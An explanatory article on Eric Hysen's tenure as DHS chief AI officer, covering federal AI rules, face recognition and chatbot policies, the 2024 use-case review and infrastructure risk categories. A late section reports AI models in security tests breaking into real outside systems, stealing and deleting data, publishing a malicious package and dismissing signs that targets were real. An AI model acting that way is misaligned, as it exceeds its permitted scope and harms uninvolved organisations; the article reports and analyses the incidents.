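# Eric Hysen on AI governance as the first chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security

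## Hysen's post at Homeland Security and his case for AI

Eric Hysen is an American technologist and former government official who became the first chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on 14 September 2023. A US federal agency's chief AI officer promotes the use of artificial intelligence and manages its risks. Hysen was already the department's chief information officer, the official in charge of its computer systems, and he held both posts until January 2025. Some press reports wrongly date the AI post from 2021. His official DHS biography, *Eric Hysen*, dates his appointment as chief information officer to 1 February 2021 and his appointment as chief AI officer to September 2023.

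The US government formed DHS from 22 agencies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By April 2023 it had 260,000 personnel, according to a speech that month by its secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023). Mayorkas listed six missions: counterterrorism, border security, immigration, the protection of computer networks and critical infrastructure (services such as power and water whose failure would endanger the public), disaster response, and the fight against crimes of exploitation. DHS agencies inspect cars at the Mexican border, screen passengers at airports, decide immigration applications and pay out disaster aid. Hysen told Congress that DHS deals with more people every day than any other federal agency. At that volume even a rare error happens often, which matters for everything he went on to say about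 AI.

Hysen studied computer science at Harvard and worked at Google as a software engineer and program manager. He then helped found the US Digital Service, a White House team that brought technologists into government, and ran its counterpart inside DHS, where his teams worked on immigration benefits, refugee admissions and international trade. After working in state government and philanthropy, he joined the Biden transition team and then returned to DHS. After leaving government, he worked at Berkeley and at the software company Salesforce.

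### The AI Task Force

Hysen took on a formal role in AI five months before he became chief AI officer. On 20 April 2023 Mayorkas signed a memo creating the DHS AI Task Force and named Hysen and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, as its co-chairs (ExecutiveGov, 2023). They had 60 days to produce a concept of operations and a progress report.

Security Magazine's *New DHS task force will use AI to mitigate threats* (2023) lists the four jobs the memo gave them. They were to use AI to screen cargo and spot goods made with forced labour, to detect fentanyl shipments and disrupt the networks behind them, and to improve the digital forensics that investigators use to find sexually abused children. The fourth job was to assess how AI would affect the security of critical infrastructure. The co-chairs reported regularly to Mayorkas, and they also had to review his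 outside advisory council's recommendations on AI and carry them out where appropriate.

The Task Force's main purpose was therefore to get AI into use. The department's civil rights office led a Responsible Use Group that oversaw the Task Force's projects and advised on their risks to individual rights, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Announces New Policies and Measures Promoting Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Task Force also wrote the department's first AI policies, two of which DHS announced together with Hysen's appointment. These policies were not Hysen's alone, since he co-chaired the Task Force and its work was done under the Secretary's authority.

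Within a month, Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on government technology, wrote to Mayorkas on behalf of the House Oversight Committee (2023) to complain that the memo did not mention border security or illegal immigration. She also complained that the administration already had too many separate AI initiatives and that another task force would add to the confusion. She wanted a single federal approach built around the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory.

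### The federal rules, 2020 to 2025

Mace's second complaint had some merit, since the rules that governed Hysen's work changed several times in five years. The first set came from Donald Trump's first administration. *Executive Order 13960* (Trump, 2020) set out nine principles for trustworthy AI in civilian government and required each agency to compile and publish a yearly list of its AI use cases, called the AI use case inventory. A use case is one application of AI to one task, such as matching a traveller's face to a passport photograph, and federal agencies count and review their AI in these units. The order excluded classified and sensitive uses, national security systems, research, and AI inside everyday products such as word processors. If a listed use broke the principles, the agency had to plan to fix or retire it.

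That was most of what existed when Hysen took the AI post. Congress had also passed a law in late 2020 requiring the White House budget office to issue guidance on agencies' AI, but by September 2023 the guidance was more than two years late. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order covered safety, privacy, discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI, according to the policy database AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It also required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, which DHS had done six weeks earlier.

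The detailed rules followed on 28 March 2024 in a memo known as M-24-10. Its author, the budget director Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined two categories of AI that needed special care:

- Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organisation, with a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights or privacy, their equal opportunities, or their access to important government services.
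- Safety-impacting AI is AI whose output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

A use could be both rights-impacting and safety-impacting. To save agencies from arguing over every case, Young also listed purposes presumed to fall into either category, including many police and immigration uses.

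Agencies had to follow minimum risk management practices for AI in either category by 1 December 2024 or stop using the system. Before use, the agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. It also had to test the system under realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped to build it review the results. Afterwards, it had to keep monitoring the system, repeat the review at least once a year, train the operators, and decide which actions the AI could not take without a human. Agencies had further duties for rights-impacting AI.

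Young gave the chief AI officer personal authority over much of this. That official could decide, after a written risk assessment, that a use did not belong on the presumptive list, and could waive a practice that would raise overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could not delegate either power and had to report each decision to the budget office within 30 days. One person was therefore responsible both for advancing AI and for deciding when its safeguards could be set aside, with reporting as the main restraint. Young allowed agencies to give the post to an existing chief information officer, as DHS had, if that person had significant expertise in AI.

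Hysen worked under the full set of rules only briefly. The deadline for the minimum practices fell seven weeks before 20 January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under the order. M-24-10 stayed in place until April 2025, when the budget office replaced it with M-25-21. The new memo differs in tone and emphasizes American dominance in AI, but FedScoop noted that it kept chief AI officers and a special process for risky uses. Risky uses now form one category, "high-impact" AI. The legal alert *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* shows that this category covers much the same areas as the earlier two: access to services, health and safety, and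 critical infrastructure. The basic arrangements that Hysen helped to set up at DHS thus outlasted the order that had required them.

### The hearing of 14 September 2023

On the day of his appointment, Hysen testified before Mace's subcommittee with Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, and Craig Martell, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of Defense. The hearing notice still listed Hysen only as chief information officer. His written testimony, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and his shorter spoken statement give the fullest early account of why he thought the department should use AI.

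Most of Hysen's argument is about officers' limited attention. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles enter the United States each day through San Ysidro, the border crossing at San Diego. The officer at the first booth has less than a minute per car and, unlike an officer at an airport, usually gets no information in advance. Cargo scanners raise the same problem. Hysen wrote that if staff had to study every image, either trade would slow dramatically or the department would need a massive increase in hiring. Software that screens everything first and flags anything unusual would let officers spend their time where the risk is.

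His first example came from San Ysidro. As a car drove up from Mexico, a machine learning model took less than 1.4 seconds to find a suspicious pattern in the car's earlier crossings. The officer considered the alert and sent the car for a closer search. Officers found nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 kilograms of methamphetamine behind the rear panels and in the fuel tank, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Hysen claimed that the drugs could have reached American streets without the alert, because the officer would probably have had no reason to look more closely. The border example was apt, given what Mace had written in May.

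The story shows that such a model can pick out a car carrying contraband that might well have passed. Hysen also gave better evidence than a single story when he said that referrals from these models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. But that figure counts only successes, and it comes without the number of searches that found nothing, the number of smugglers the model missed, or the success rate of officers working from their own suspicions.

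A rough calculation shows how much the first of these matters. Hysen gave no error rates, so the ones here are invented. If the model wrongly flagged one car in every thousand at San Ysidro, it would have produced 40 false alerts a day, or about 10,000 between New Year and the hearing. Even if all 240 seizures had happened at this one crossing, fewer than one alert in forty would have found drugs. With one false alert in ten thousand cars, nearly one in five would have. The 240 seizures are consistent with either rate, so they don't show whether the tool is remarkably good or mostly inconveniences innocent drivers (which may still be worth it to catch fentanyl).

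The second example was Operation Renewed Hope, an investigation into online child sexual abuse that the department's investigators had completed the month before. They identified 311 previously unknown victims, and the operation led to the rescue of several from continuing abuse and the arrest of suspected perpetrators. Machine learning had sharpened old images and produced new leads, and Hysen credited it with turning cold cases into rescues and arrests. But the 311 identifications came from the whole operation, which by his own account also relied on the skill of agents and partners in the United States and abroad. It is impossible to tell from his testimony how much AI helped, because he did not say how many victims investigators found through an enhanced image or how often such an image had pointed them to the wrong person.

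For the third, Hysen described a trip to Detroit. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport checkpoints, had started a program there with Delta Air Lines that let enrolled passengers drop a bag, pass security and board by having their photo taken. The software turns the live photo into a numerical template and compares it with templates of photos that passengers have already given the government, such as passport photos. Passengers opt in and can switch back to an ordinary identity check at any time. Hysen had used the program himself without taking his boarding pass out of his pocket.

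That supports the claim of convenience well enough. But Hysen also claimed that the system saves time, that it verifies identity "more effectively than the human eye", and that thorough testing had shown it to be free of demographic bias. Each of these is a comparison that needs figures for both sides, including how often the software and the officers each accept the wrong person or reject the right one, and whether those rates differ between groups of passengers. Hysen mentioned the testing in his testimony but gave no results from it, so the gap between claim and evidence is wider here than in his other examples.

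A five-minute statement to Congress leaves no room for technical detail, and every witness at such a hearing presents successes. Hysen also acknowledged risks. He had told a Senate subcommittee in June that the danger of biased results from the department's own AI was real and that the Task Force was still early in its work, HSToday reported. At the House hearing he promised rigorous testing and described AI as support for decisions that officers would continue to make. His spoken commitment on explainability was slightly weaker than the one Mayorkas had made in April. Mayorkas had said the department's AI would be "clearly explainable to the people we serve", while Hysen said it would be transparent and explainable "to the extent possible".

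Martell came closest of the witnesses to asking for the missing numbers. He described modern AI as statistics at scale and told the House Oversight Committee that "every model will sometimes get it wrong", so an agency has to know when a model fails and have people in place to catch the failure in each use case. By that standard, Hysen had described the three systems only when they worked. Six months later, Young listed several purposes as presumptively rights-impacting, including law enforcement's tracking of personal vehicles over time, the forensic analysis of criminal evidence, and the use of biometrics to identify one person among many in public places. All three of Hysen's examples appear to fall on that list or very near it. If so, the department would have had to produce the kind of test results that his testimony lacked for each of them.

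At the hearing, Hysen made a case for the government as a user of AI but took no position on regulating AI outside government, including what the companies that build it should have to do. Representative Nick Langworthy asked the witnesses about regulatory sandboxes, which the European Parliament had included in its AI Act. These are supervised settings in which companies can try out new products. Hysen said he had "nothing to add on regulatory approaches" and deferred to the White House. That was a proper answer for an official whose new post concerned the department's own systems.

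## Rules for using AI inside the department

Hysen wanted separate rules for each kind of AI. In FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*, he explained that because AI is so broad, "we are issuing specific guidance on different types of AI technology". Face recognition software can point officers to the wrong person, while a chatbot can expose whatever an employee types into it, so a rule written for one does little about the other. The drawback is that any kind of AI without its own policy is covered only by DHS's general policy on buying and using AI until somebody writes one.

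### Face recognition

Face recognition was the first technology to get its own rules. DHS Directive 026-11, dated 11 September 2023, covered software that compares faces with stored images and software that only captures faces. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, summarised its main requirements. The department had to test every system to national and international standards and approve it through a department-wide review. US citizens could opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement. Officers could not base any law enforcement or civil enforcement action on a face match alone. The directive also prohibited indiscriminate, wide-scale surveillance and the targeting of people for exercising their constitutional rights, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025).

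The opt-out guaranteed nothing to noncitizens or to anyone officers stopped. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* adds that the directive treated age as a protected characteristic but included no specific safeguards for children.

When DHS (2023) announced the directive, Hysen promised that the new policies would keep the department's AI "free from discrimination". DHS later published some evidence for this. Its fully operational facial recognition systems, such as those used for identity checks at airports, worked more than 99% of the time on average and did very well across demographic groups, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition*. This improved on Hysen's assurance to Congress, which he had given without evidence. But travellers at an airport face the camera and want the software to recognise them,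 so it would be a mistake to expect the same accuracy from a photo taken in the street.

By late 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were taking such photos. In a coalition letter, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, complained that ICE let nobody opt out and that agents could apparently treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status, even against contrary evidence. The lack of an opt-out probably didn't breach the directive, which exempted law enforcement from its opt-out rule. If agents do treat a match as definitive and the directive still applies, they are breaching its ban on acting on a match alone. DHS took the directive off its website about three weeks after Trump's inauguration, but removing the text doesn't in itself repeal it.

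### Commercial generative AI

On 24 October 2023, Hysen signed a memo on commercial generative AI tools, meaning publicly available systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Employees who wanted to use one needed a manager's permission and then had to attend a training session, which the department held weekly, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing 'good interest' in using public generative AI tools*. They could use only conditionally approved tools, which at first included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2, and could enter only information already available to the public. Hysen suggested using the tools for research, meeting preparation and first drafts that a human would then review.

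Hysen wrote that DHS "must enable and encourage" responsible use of these products, and that he had found them valuable himself. He told FedScoop that employees' workload was growing and that AI could cut the time officers spent on routine paperwork. He also credited Mayorkas, who had tried ChatGPT soon after its release and kept asking how the department could benefit from such tools.

The public-information limit was a sensible way to begin, because employees who followed it would not put secrets into the tools. But Hysen told FedScoop that the department was not tracking how much employees used each tool, which would have made it hard to tell how much time the tools saved. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later found that some privacy reviews were unfinished, including some for generative AI tools, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy,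 civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

In December 2024 DHS launched DHSChat, an internal chatbot that could handle non-public information. *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce 2024) reports that it went to about 19,000 headquarters employees and to pilot users in ten agencies. By then thousands of employees had trained on the commercial tools. DHSChat used the same technology in a secure environment, so Hysen's department could let staff work with internal documents without relaxing the 2023 rule for public tools.

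In May 2025, a department memo ended employees' access to commercial AI tools, reversing Hysen's decision to allow them. The reversal does not show that his rule had caused a leak, and by then at least headquarters staff had an alternative.

Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. He was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks. The files were marked "for official use only" and set off several automated security warnings, according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. He had an exception to use ChatGPT that other employees did not have. CISA described this access as "short-term and limited". Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate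 Judiciary Committee, asked for the reasons for the exception and a list of the files.

Uploading such files would have broken the 2023 rule, so it would be unfair to blame the rule for the reported upload. But the reported upload does show how much any rule of this kind depends on the user. Hysen's rule relied on training and users' own judgement to keep internal documents out of public tools, and in this case neither seniority nor automatic warnings were enough.

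### The review of December 2024

Hysen's largest project as chief AI officer was the review that the White House budget office's memo M-24-10 required of every federal agency. He published the results on 16 December 2024 with a new AI inventory, which listed 158 active use cases, up from 67 in 2023.

Much of that increase came from better counting. His staff had searched for uses missing from earlier lists, and the department's AI governance board had told them to disclose as many as possible, including sensitive ones. The staff also merged near-duplicates and marked entries that had only ever been ideas. The list excluded intelligence work and ordinary commercial software, but one entry covered all everyday use of commercial generative AI.

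Other totals measure different things. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives counts for each part of the department that add up to 197 because they include inactive entries. This is probably the source of the "almost 200" that some critics cite. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 183 for 2024 and 41 for 2023. It worked from the same inventories, so it must have counted entries differently.

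Hysen classified 39 use cases as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, of which 29 were in use and ten were still in preparation. He also mentioned a total of 40 on 1 December. The two figures are consistent if one planned system was retired and another turned out to be in use already. By his account, 24 of the 29 met the minimum risk management practices. Fourteen of the 29 involved face recognition or capture and had already gone through review under the 2023 directive.

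The other five got extensions from the budget office until 1 December 2025:

- CBP Translate, which officers of Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use for informal conversations
- Babel and Fivecast ONYX, which search social media for material on people whom CBP is already investigating
- a body scanner for pedestrians at CBP facilities
- a tool that finds and crops faces in video evidence

Hysen said the department still needed information from vendors about the tools' training data, their accuracy, and how the vendors monitored performance. So officers were using these five tools on the public before the department had all the facts it needed to judge them.

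Hysen issued no waivers, but he ruled that 27 use cases on the budget office's presumptive list did not meet the definitions. Such a ruling frees a system from all of the practices, whereas a waiver may lift only one.

Some of the 27 are easy to accept, such as a program that warns people applying for a work permit that their uploaded photo may be too poor to print. They can ignore the warning without affecting their application. CBP's autonomous surveillance towers are harder to accept. They use AI to identify whether an object near the border is a human, and agents look at each image before acting. Hysen concluded that the AI was therefore not a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. He would have ruled otherwise if it had predicted who was a smuggler or sent out agents by itself. Because of public interest, he still told CBP to meet the minimum practices by 1 February 2025,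 which was after he left.

Hysen reached the opposite conclusion about ICE's Hurricane Score, a rating of how likely a noncitizen released under electronic monitoring is to stop complying. ICE officers use it as one of many factors, and he ruled that this was enough to make it rights-impacting. This seems inconsistent with his decision on the towers, where human review counted in the system's favour. The best defence of the difference is probably that an officer can't tell whether a score is right by looking at it, as an agent can when checking whether a picture shows a person.

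The Hurricane Score is also the clearest case of the review changing something. Hysen's team found that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. They then compared scores with what people later did and concluded that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. ICE had used the score since 2019, but neither of Hysen's technology-specific policies covered risk scores, so the problem emerged only under the government-wide rules. But Hysen gave no figures for the new tests, and a score that is equally accurate for every group can still be inaccurate for all of them. ICE may also supervise people with high scores more closely, which could change how they behave and make the comparison harder to interpret.

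A related ICE tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, recommends whether to detain someone after an immigration arrest. It did not go through the AI review because Hysen decided that it was not AI. It only applies rules that people wrote, and M-24-10 excluded such systems. His reading of the memo looks correct, but it is odd that a detention tool was left out of a review that covered a photo checker.

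### What the critics disputed

Three days after Hysen's post, 13 members of Congress wrote to Mayorkas, Young and Hysen, asking DHS to suspend its AI until it followed the federal rules (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024). Their letter named the Hurricane Score, the Risk Classification Assessment and Asylum Text Analytics, a program for spotting possible fraud in asylum claims. In his post, Hysen had already explained why he thought the score complied and why the assessment fell outside the rules. DHS had shut down Asylum Text Analytics by the end of 2024, according to *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025).

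Paromita Shah runs Just Futures Law, a legal group that had met DHS officials and pressed them to close programs. She says this pressure ended some of them and led to direct replies from the department. Her strongest criticism is that DHS would not tell people or their lawyers when AI had influenced a decision, and gave them no meaningful way to challenge it. Members of Congress asked about the same problem in their letter. Hysen described tests, training and internal reviews, but these don't help people who don't know that a score exists.

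Shah also objects that DHS certified its own compliance and kept systems it had found to be rights-impacting. These objections apply more to the federal rules than to Hysen, because M-24-10 allowed rights-impacting AI that met the minimum practices, and the independent reviewer it called for could be a colleague.

New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that at least 58 project descriptions mentioned automation, but the department listed only one project as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention. The difference is a reason to ask questions, but it is weak evidence of misclassification, because plenty of automation, such as sorting files, makes no decisions about people.

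The most damaging criticism concerns the phrase "a principal basis" in the federal definition. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that the phrase requires the AI to be only an important factor, not the main one. DHS instead seemed to exempt a tool whenever a human reviewed its output. The towers, for example, exist to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining people. ICE was also developing a live translation tool, which DHS classed as not rights-impacting even though agents would probably use it to explain rights and deadlines to migrants. By 2026 DHS listed what appears to be the same tool as high-impact, so the critics seem to have been right about it.

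Just Security also objected to how little DHS disclosed about risks. CBP used the same paragraph for every rights-impacting or safety-impacting system that had no extension. In it, CBP said that it had found and mitigated the risks and that the details might be too sensitive to publish. The article did credit the inventory with leading other agencies in transparency and called Hysen's intervention on bias an important role for a chief AI officer.

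### Human decisions as a safeguard

Much of Hysen's case rests on the idea that AI is safer when a person makes the final decision. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican with a background in law enforcement, questioned this at the September 2023 hearing. He asked whether AI could dull officers' instincts, as satellite navigation has left many people unable to read a map. Hysen acknowledged the risk but described AI as "decision support" and said officers remained responsible for their decisions. He added that paperwork also dulls officers' focus. Higgins said this was the answer he had hoped for.

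Hysen established who is responsible for a decision, but not whether that person would still judge well, which is what Higgins had asked. The members of Congress who wrote in 2024 cited research that people tend to defer to automated results and are generally poor at judging their accuracy. They asked DHS how often immigration officers depart from what an AI tool recommends. This is the right measurement to ask for, because if officers almost never overrule a tool, either the tool is nearly perfect or their review adds little, and a check of past cases could show which. Hysen's post doesn't give this figure for the Hurricane Score or any other system.

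Human review is therefore a good safeguard when the officer has time and independent evidence, as with a clear image from a tower. It is much weaker for a risk score, or for a face match that an agent may treat as conclusive.

### Promoting and policing AI

The 2024 review tested whether Hysen could both promote and oversee AI. Senior officials in each agency first assessed a use case. The privacy office, the civil rights office and the office of the chief information officer then reviewed it, and Hysen made the final decision. He was also the chief information officer, so he ran one of the three reviewing offices.

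In 2024 he used this power with some independence. He delayed the Hurricane Score for testing and imposed safeguards on the towers even though he thought the rules did not require them. An outside reviewer without control of the department's technology might have found it harder to get ICE to run new tests.

But the offices meant to restrain him were weak. In an audit released as Hysen's term ended, the inspector general praised the creation of his post but named 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). Biometric Update reported that the privacy office had no formal way to track its own compliance reviews and that the civil rights office had only a draft framework for assessing AI. The auditors also found no formal process for validating the inventory's data. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case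 for AI* (2026) reports that DHS at first left 66 use cases out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system. Hysen's review probably caught many of these. Even so, the arrangement depended heavily on one official's willingness to be strict, and Shah reports that the new administration then gutted the civil rights office.

### The 2025 inventory

DHS's next full inventory, published in January 2026, listed 238 use cases, of which about 205 were active. Nextgov found that law enforcement was the most common purpose, with 86 use cases, and that ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year to 51.

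DHS put 51 active AI uses in the new "high-impact" category and ruled out another 46 that were presumed high-impact under the rules, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). That made high-impact uses about a quarter of all active uses, the same share as in Hysen's review. The share of active uses ruled out rose from about 17% to 22%.

For most of the 46, DHS argued that the AI only supported a decision. One was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts information for deportation officers from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that its output was only address data and not a principal basis for action. Hysen had made much the same argument about the towers, but he had also issued an order to apply the safeguards anyway.

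Mobile Fortify, the phone app ICE agents use to check faces and fingerprints, counted as high-impact. Agents had used it since May 2025, but by January 2026 ICE had not finished the impact assessment, which M-24-10 had required before use, or the plans for monitoring harm. People also had no way to appeal a result.

The new rules gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum practices or stop using a high-impact system. DHS did not update its inventory until July, as FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). By then, ICE had retired the Hurricane Score. It had also moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a system from the minimum practices. CBP stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted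 the risk information it had published. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

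## AI in critical infrastructure and the AI Safety and Security Board

Hysen could write rules for the department's own AI, but DHS also helps protect power grids, pipelines and water systems that other organisations own. His part in this work was smaller. CISA and Mayorkas's advisers led most of it, and Hysen's statements about it are short.

### What Hysen meant by AI safety

To Hysen, AI safety meant both making sure that any AI an organisation uses is reliable and respects people's rights, and defending against people who use AI to do harm. In written testimony to Congress in September 2023, he promised that DHS would test its systems for bias, privacy harms and other risks, and defend the country against "malicious use" of AI.

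At the hearing, Langworthy asked how DHS was preparing for adversaries' increasingly powerful cyberattacks on critical systems. Hysen answered that hostile use of AI against federal and infrastructure networks had worried the administration throughout its term. He said DHS was working with CISA to help infrastructure organisations protect the AI they used and strengthen their cybersecurity in general. The help with general cybersecurity is probably more useful, because an attacker with AI often still needs an ordinary weakness such as a stolen password. Hysen gave no example of an attack using AI and did not explain what help an operator would get.

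Hysen did not mention people losing control of advanced AI, or AI causing a catastrophe, in his testimony or at the hearing. No public statement by him on either subject is known. Meyer, another former DHS official who worked on AI, discussed such risks in Nextgov/FCW's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024). He saw a danger in AI weapons reaching the wrong hands and in humans losing control of future systems, but opposed onerous restrictions on developing such systems.

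Hysen's silence is weak evidence of what he believed, since his job mainly concerned the department's own systems. DHS (2024) announced a report on one route to catastrophe, the possible misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the department's office for countering such weapons worked on the report.

### Leading by example

Hysen's main argument about AI safety outside DHS comes from a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 19 March 2024. The better DHS became at using AI itself, he said, the better it could "support and drive nationwide efforts around AI safety", MeriTalk (2024) reported. Spelled out, the argument has four premises, of which Hysen stated the first two and the others are needed to reach his conclusion:

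1. DHS learns to use AI safely by using it in its own work.
2. Industry has no settled practices for AI yet, so companies can learn from what DHS finds out.
3. Practices that work inside DHS also work in the organisations that run infrastructure.
4. Those organisations will adopt them.

The December 2024 review supports the idea that DHS learned from its own use of AI, because it led to new bias tests for the Hurricane Score. But learning was uneven, and companies can't copy practices that DHS doesn't disclose. At the same conference, Hysen warned that openness about AI would be hard for parts of the department that usually work in secret, according to FedScoop's *AI transparency creates 'big cultural challenge' for parts of DHS*.

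Hysen had a reasonable case that industry was still learning about AI too. He said government had adopted personal computers, the internet and cloud computing late and had borrowed industry's methods each time, but with AI it was learning alongside companies and could help set good practices for them. This is plausible for chatbots, which were new to everybody, but less plausible for the machinery of a power station, where the operator knows far more than DHS about what can go wrong.

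The argument is weakest where it extends the department's experience in offices and at border crossings to power grids. Some of the department's practices would transfer well, such as testing a system before use, asking vendors how accurate it is and keeping internal documents out of public chatbots. But most of the systems Hysen reviewed flag a person or an image for an officer to consider. Software that balances electricity supply may have to act before anybody could review its decision, and a mistake could cut off power to a whole city. Hysen's preferred safeguard, a human who makes the final decision, is much harder to use there.

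He also lacked the authority that had made his internal rules work. He could tell CBP to apply safeguards to its surveillance towers, but he could only try to persuade a private pipeline company.

Biden's executive order required the federal agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors to assess AI risks in each sector by January 2024, and DHS gave them a template. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed all 17 assessments. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published two days after Hysen's internal review, found that every assessment identified uses of AI, but only one gave the likelihood of harm and none combined likelihood and impact into a level of risk.

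An agency that ranks risks by impact alone, ignoring likelihood, can easily choose the wrong priority. Suppose one failure would cost $1 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening this year, while another would cost $10 million and has a one-in-five chance. The agency would rank the first failure higher, even though its expected cost is $1 million and the second's is $2 million.

The department's template had not asked for likelihood. DHS accepted the criticism and promised better guidance by the end of March 2025, but Trump revoked the order behind the assessments in January 2025, shortly before the second round was due. The agencies had only 90 days for the first round, and CISA officials said there was little past data to work from. CISA rather than Hysen ran the process, so the gaps were not his fault. They still count against his argument, because if good practice did not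 spread reliably from DHS to other federal agencies, there is little reason to expect it to reach a water company without much more work.

### Three categories of risk

In April 2024 DHS published safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, which CISA had led. They sort the risks into three categories, which CISA had first sent to federal agencies in late 2023. GAO gives the definitions:

- Attacks using AI: somebody uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical attack or a cyberattack.
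- Attacks on AI systems: somebody manipulates the AI that supports infrastructure so that it does harm.
- Failures of design and implementation: AI malfunctions or behaves in unintended ways because of faults in how people planned, built or ran it.

Dimitri Kusnezov, who led the AI Task Force with Hysen, warned that attackers could use AI to flood emergency call centres with false reports from automated voices, MeriTalk reported. Such a voice might pretend to be hiding from a gunman in a primary school and answer the operator's questions in real time.

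In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that were harder to classify. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

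These incidents are best classified as failures of design and implementation, even though they were attacks using AI from the victims' perspective. No person had chosen the victims or wanted to harm them, and nobody had tampered with the models.

That category covers two faults here, one in operations and one in the models. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and recklessly pursued their tasks. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents, though it would not have corrected the models'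 behavior.

The categories also don't distinguish whose AI failed. An infrastructure operator can test and monitor the AI it runs, but these victims were not running Claude and could only treat it like any other intruder. An operator that looked for an "implementation failure" in its own AI after such an incident would find nothing. DHS could fix this by separating failures of an operator's own AI from harm caused by someone else's.

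A Python repository is far less critical than a power grid. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so this was not AI escaping human control in the strongest sense. But it does not fit neatly into Hysen's idea of safety either, because nobody had used the models with hostile intent and the organisations harmed had not deployed them.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

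Biden's order also required DHS to set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. Mayorkas announced the AI Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024 and served as its non-voting chair. Under DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the Board's duties were "solely advisory". Members had two-year terms, but the secretary could remove them at any time. Because the subject was sensitive, Mayorkas exempted the Board from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings.

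SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists the board's 22 members, 13 of whom were chief executives of large companies. Ten ran technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The other three ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Six members came from civil rights groups, universities and other research or non-profit organisations, and three were public officials. Surprisingly for a board on critical infrastructure, no electricity or water company had a seat.

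The Board first met in early May. Mayorkas said afterwards that members had described civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*.

Hysen seems to have had no formal role on the Board. DHS mentioned him in its announcement only as chief AI officer. Matthew Ferraro, an adviser to Mayorkas, helped set up the Board and served as its executive director, according to IAPP's *Matthew Ferraro*. CISA had its own chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, for work with infrastructure operators. A 2025 conference biography of Hysen credits him with driving the safe adoption of AI in critical infrastructure but does not mention the Board. No public statement by Hysen about the Board has come to light either, so responsibility for its work rests mostly with Mayorkas, his staff and the members.

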